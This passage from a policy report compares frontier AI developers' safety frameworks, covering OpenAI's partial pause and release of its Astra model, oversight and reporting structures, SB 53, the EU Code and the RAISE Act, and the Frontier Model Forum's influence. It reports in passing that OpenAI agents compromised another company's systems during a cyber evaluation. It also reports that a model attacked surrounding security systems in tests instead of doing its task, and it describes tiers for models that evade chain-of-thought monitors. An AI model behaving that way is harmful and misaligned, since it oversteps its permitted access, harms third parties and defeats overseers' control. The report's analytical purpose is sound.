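Google DeepMind also includes marginal risk among the factors it may weigh, so at least three of the six members now have some way of taking competitors into account. This is a form of harmonization, but the Forum didn't ask for it, and the Components brief does not recommend such clauses. The closest the Forum came was in June 2025, when it left open the question of baselines. Choosing a baseline for a test is a much smaller step than relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weak.

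### What happened with Astra

OpenAI's Astra model was the first test of the promise to stop at the Critical level. For cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed when OpenAI wrote the rule in April 2025, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

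On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra unless the work met new, stricter security controls, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model for dangerous or unauthorized actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown in development that the framework required, although the framework's word was "halt".

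OpenAI also paused training more fully, for a different reason. After the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents compromised another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered some of Astra's training, though Astra had not been involved in the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold and that a significant number of other workloads involving Astra or cyber models remained paused. Smaller-scale training was continuing.

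OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. If its staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It reported that in tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing an assigned task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did.

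Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how the promise is read. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, so it could argue that the duty to halt had not begun. It could also argue that its new controls were the missing standard, and that work meeting them was allowed. But OpenAI had earlier treated models as High when it could not rule that level out. By the same approach, it should have stopped Astra's development on 7 August until the standard was ready, but its response, though substantial, was only a partial pause.

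OpenAI more clearly missed its own expectation about updating the framework. On 18 August it was still promising to revise the document, and two weeks later it designated Astra under the April 2025 text. To decide on release, it asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, the same phrase it uses for High models. The critic had complained in 2025 that this phrase could describe the right standard for *any* level of danger. As a result, outsiders had no written Critical standard against which to check OpenAI's decision on its first Critical release.

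OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organizations got it first, and paying subscribers and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the model, listed stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training) among the company's new internal protections. Neither OpenAI's August announcements nor *Path to Astra* invoked the clause about rivals' safeguards, so the company appears to have judged the release on its ordinary terms.

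CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model, in the company's words, "didn't quite meet the bar".

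## Oversight and reporting, and what made the frameworks alike

The companies' promises leave a great deal to judgment, so it matters who judges and whether anyone else can check their decisions. The Forum used its softest wording on this subject, and the companies' arrangements differ widely.

### Who approves a release and who checks

| Company | Final decision on a release | Role of the board | Outside review of the evidence | Who handles changes to the framework |
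|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Receives every Risk Report | Required in narrow circumstances | The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | A committee can delay a release | Optional | For the May 2026 document, the legal team, with the board committee seeing material changes |
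| Google | An "appropriate governance function" | Not described | Experts "as needed" | Unnamed corporate bodies review them |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversees compliance in general | Outside experts "where appropriate" | The same two executives |

At Anthropic, the two executives decide first. They then send the Risk Report and staff criticisms of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose job is to hold the company to its public mission. If marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's case for going ahead, the board and the Trust must also approve the report, so the two executives cannot on their own justify going ahead by pointing to rivals' recklessness.

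In a Risk Report, Anthropic assesses, for each kind of threat, the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also report where its practice departed from what the last report described and which published safety goals it missed. It can cut sensitive material from the public version but has to disclose each cut. At least 200 employees see the full text. Before July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance.

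Anthropic has to commission an outside review only if a report both covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and omits so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request one. In February 2026, Anthropic said its models did not yet require a review, although it was running pilots. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in the company, and they see almost everything. But they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have made their decision, so a critical review could embarrass Anthropic but could not block the decision. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, welcomed the reports but found that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

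Meta releases each frontier model with a preparedness report on the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. It also promises to disclose some things that a company might prefer to keep quiet, such as signs that training has made a model's reasoning harder to read. Nobody outside Meta has to review the report. For models used only by its own staff, Meta plans to send a summary of the risks to "relevant authorities" as appropriate. Anthropic includes such models in its public reports if they pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

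Google's section on governance is a single paragraph. Google writes that it has allocated responsibilities clearly across the organization, but it names no office or committee, so an outsider who suspected that Google had broken its own rules would not know from the framework whom to ask. Google also does not promise a public risk report in the framework. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google will "aim to share" information with governments.

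OpenAI's oversight is closer to Anthropic's. Its Safety Advisory Group, which already existed under the 2023 beta framework, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) added that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a central review before release. Under its framework, Microsoft also uses outside evaluators, and experts who are not on the model's development team decide when to bring them in. Amazon's 2025 framework leaves the release decision to senior leaders.

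Anthropic has the clearest procedure for employees who think the company has broken its rules. They can report anonymously, choose between recipients, and take a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member. The board hears about all such reports every quarter. In April 2026, Meta was still developing its procedure. It planned to send every report to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others, so the executive who approved a release would also receive complaints about it.

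These channels matter because outsiders can rarely spot a breach. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some of them had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These lapses were minor, but outsiders would probably never have noticed them.

### What the laws require

When the Forum published its brief, frameworks were voluntary. California changed that with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to describe how the company:

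- sets thresholds and tests models against them
- applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate before release or extensive internal use
- uses outside assessors
- protects unreleased model weights
- responds to safety incidents
- makes sure that its own staff carry all this out
- draws on national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices"

Developers must also report serious incidents and send summaries of the risks they find in internal use to the state. The law protects whistleblowers. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is little for companies of this size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom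 vetoed.

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs the chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework and a report on each model. It must address four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company identifies how harm could occur, analyzes the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on this chapter and partly on METR's own list of elements that existing frameworks share.

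New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports.

All three require companies to cover similar subjects and disclose similar information, but let each company set the level of AI capability at which it must act.

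### How the companies responded

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents for regulators. Anthropic's came first, on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the company as the first major AI company to detail its plans. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework uses tiers to rate models on cyberattacks, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and sabotage and loss of control. It therefore covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which have no threshold in the company's voluntary policy.

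OpenAI followed on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The upper two cyber tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels of the Preparedness Framework. The loss-of-control tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, go further than the Preparedness Framework, which has no levels for evading oversight. A model reaches the middle tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought.

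On paper, then, these two companies look more alike in what they tell regulators than in their voluntary policies.

Microsoft, Google and Meta revised their existing frameworks. In February 2026, Microsoft began screening every model covered by frontier requirements under laws such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It also added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the three risks it already tracked, too late for METR's December 2025 comparison. Meta now counts a model as frontier if, among other possible criteria, its training used at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure in SB 53. Its plan to send authorities a summary of internal risks also matches a duty under that law. Google lists Anthropic's page on SB 53 compliance among its sources. Amazon's framework, from early 2025, is older than all three legal instruments.

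### The case for crediting the Forum

The case for giving the Forum credit depends on three premises:

1. The six frameworks are alike.
2. They grew more alike after the Components brief came out in November 2024.
3. The brief caused this.

All six companies set thresholds, test models against them and promise safeguards, and all six have a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. They agree much less on what a company must do after a model crosses a threshold. They also differ widely on oversight, where Anthropic has detailed procedures and Google has one paragraph.

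The frameworks have grown more alike in structure and in some of the risks they cover, but not in their promises to halt development. Three of the six members had no framework when the brief appeared, and all six had one by April 2025, so they certainly have more structure in common. More of the frameworks also cover loss of control. But the promises to halt development have weakened in different ways, and the companies have split over nuclear and radiological weapons, for which Google and Microsoft have thresholds and OpenAI and Anthropic no longer do.

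The third premise is the weakest, because the AI summit in Paris explains the timing of the frameworks better than the brief does. The brief set no deadline, but the signatories of the Seoul Commitments had promised to publish frameworks by the summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind, which already had a framework, published its second version on 4 February. Meta published its framework 87 days after the brief, Microsoft published in the same month as Meta, and Amazon had published by April. Those dates are also consistent with the premise, but Microsoft itself traces the "genesis" of its framework to Seoul.

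Agreement with the brief's contents cannot show that a company used it either, because the Frontier Model Forum had taken so much of them from members' frameworks and the Seoul Commitments. In footnotes, the Forum also referred readers to METR's August 2024 list of common elements for examples of how frameworks handled the subjects in the brief's table, and cited a policy by Magic, an AI company outside the Forum. A company that followed the brief closely would have ended up with much the same document as one that copied Anthropic's framework or worked through the Seoul text.

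Companies outside the Forum offer a rough comparison. METR's December 2025 study covered twelve developers, only six of them Forum members, and found many elements in common. If membership were the main cause, the non-members' frameworks would probably differ more from the members'. But the non-members may also have read the Forum's briefs, which are public.

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its policy had encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight. Anthropic is praising its own policy here, and both rivals could have been responding to the same public pressure, but the order of events is consistent with its claim. The Forum's brief came after all three frameworks, so it cannot have caused any of them to exist.

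Anthropic and METR were both early influences. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing responsible scaling policies, and METR was also involved in the list that the Forum later cited.

### Citations and borrowed wording

Five of the companies have texts from 2026 in which one can look for the Forum by name.

| Text | Mention of the Forum | Other influences the company names |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A link to its technical reports | The UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI |
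| Microsoft, February 2026 | Its security practices and its work on safety mitigations | The Seoul Commitments |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Its feedback on identifying risks, "where appropriate" | METR's proposal and several official standards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | None, only "industry groups" | None as a model for the policy |
| Meta, version 2 | None | "Peer companies", unnamed |

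Google's link is the best direct evidence of the Forum's influence, because it appears in a footnote on the sources that informed the framework. But it is one of six links there, and it leads to the technical series that began in April 2025. None of the mentions in the table refers to the Components brief. SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they use industry-consensus best practices, so a company might cite the Forum to satisfy the law as well as to acknowledge its influence.

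Shared wording is more revealing than shared structure, because companies working separately seldom choose the same phrases. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta all define loss of control as losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, although Meta adds "contain". Microsoft and OpenAI both describe manipulation as strategically distorting human behavior. Google and Meta each promise to review their framework early if they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy, or their adherence to it, "has been materially undermined".

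These phrases follow the EU Code of Practice. None of them is in the Components brief.

Meta's addition of loss of control to its framework might have been the best example of the Forum's influence, but the Code may also have prompted it. The Forum declared an emerging consensus on advanced autonomous behavior in June 2025, ten months before Meta made the change. The Code, which came out in July 2025, made loss of control one of its four risks, and Meta's definition resembles the Code's. The Forum's June report also separated a model's inherent risk from its residual risk, as Google's framework does, but the next step in Google's process, a "risk acceptance determination", uses the language of the Code.

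The law was not an independent cause either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most pro-regulatory proposals failed. Anthropic likewise said SB 53 formalized practices that responsible developers already followed. Companies wrote the first frameworks, legislators made parts of them legal requirements, and the companies then revised their frameworks to fit the law.

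The Forum could have influenced the frameworks in ways that the published texts don't show. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already members when they wrote theirs, and discussions at the Forum may have helped them learn what their peers would accept or avoid some false starts. Only drafts, minutes or participants' recollections could establish that. The Forum made no such claim when it published the brief, which it hoped would be "a useful starting point" for companies writing their own frameworks.
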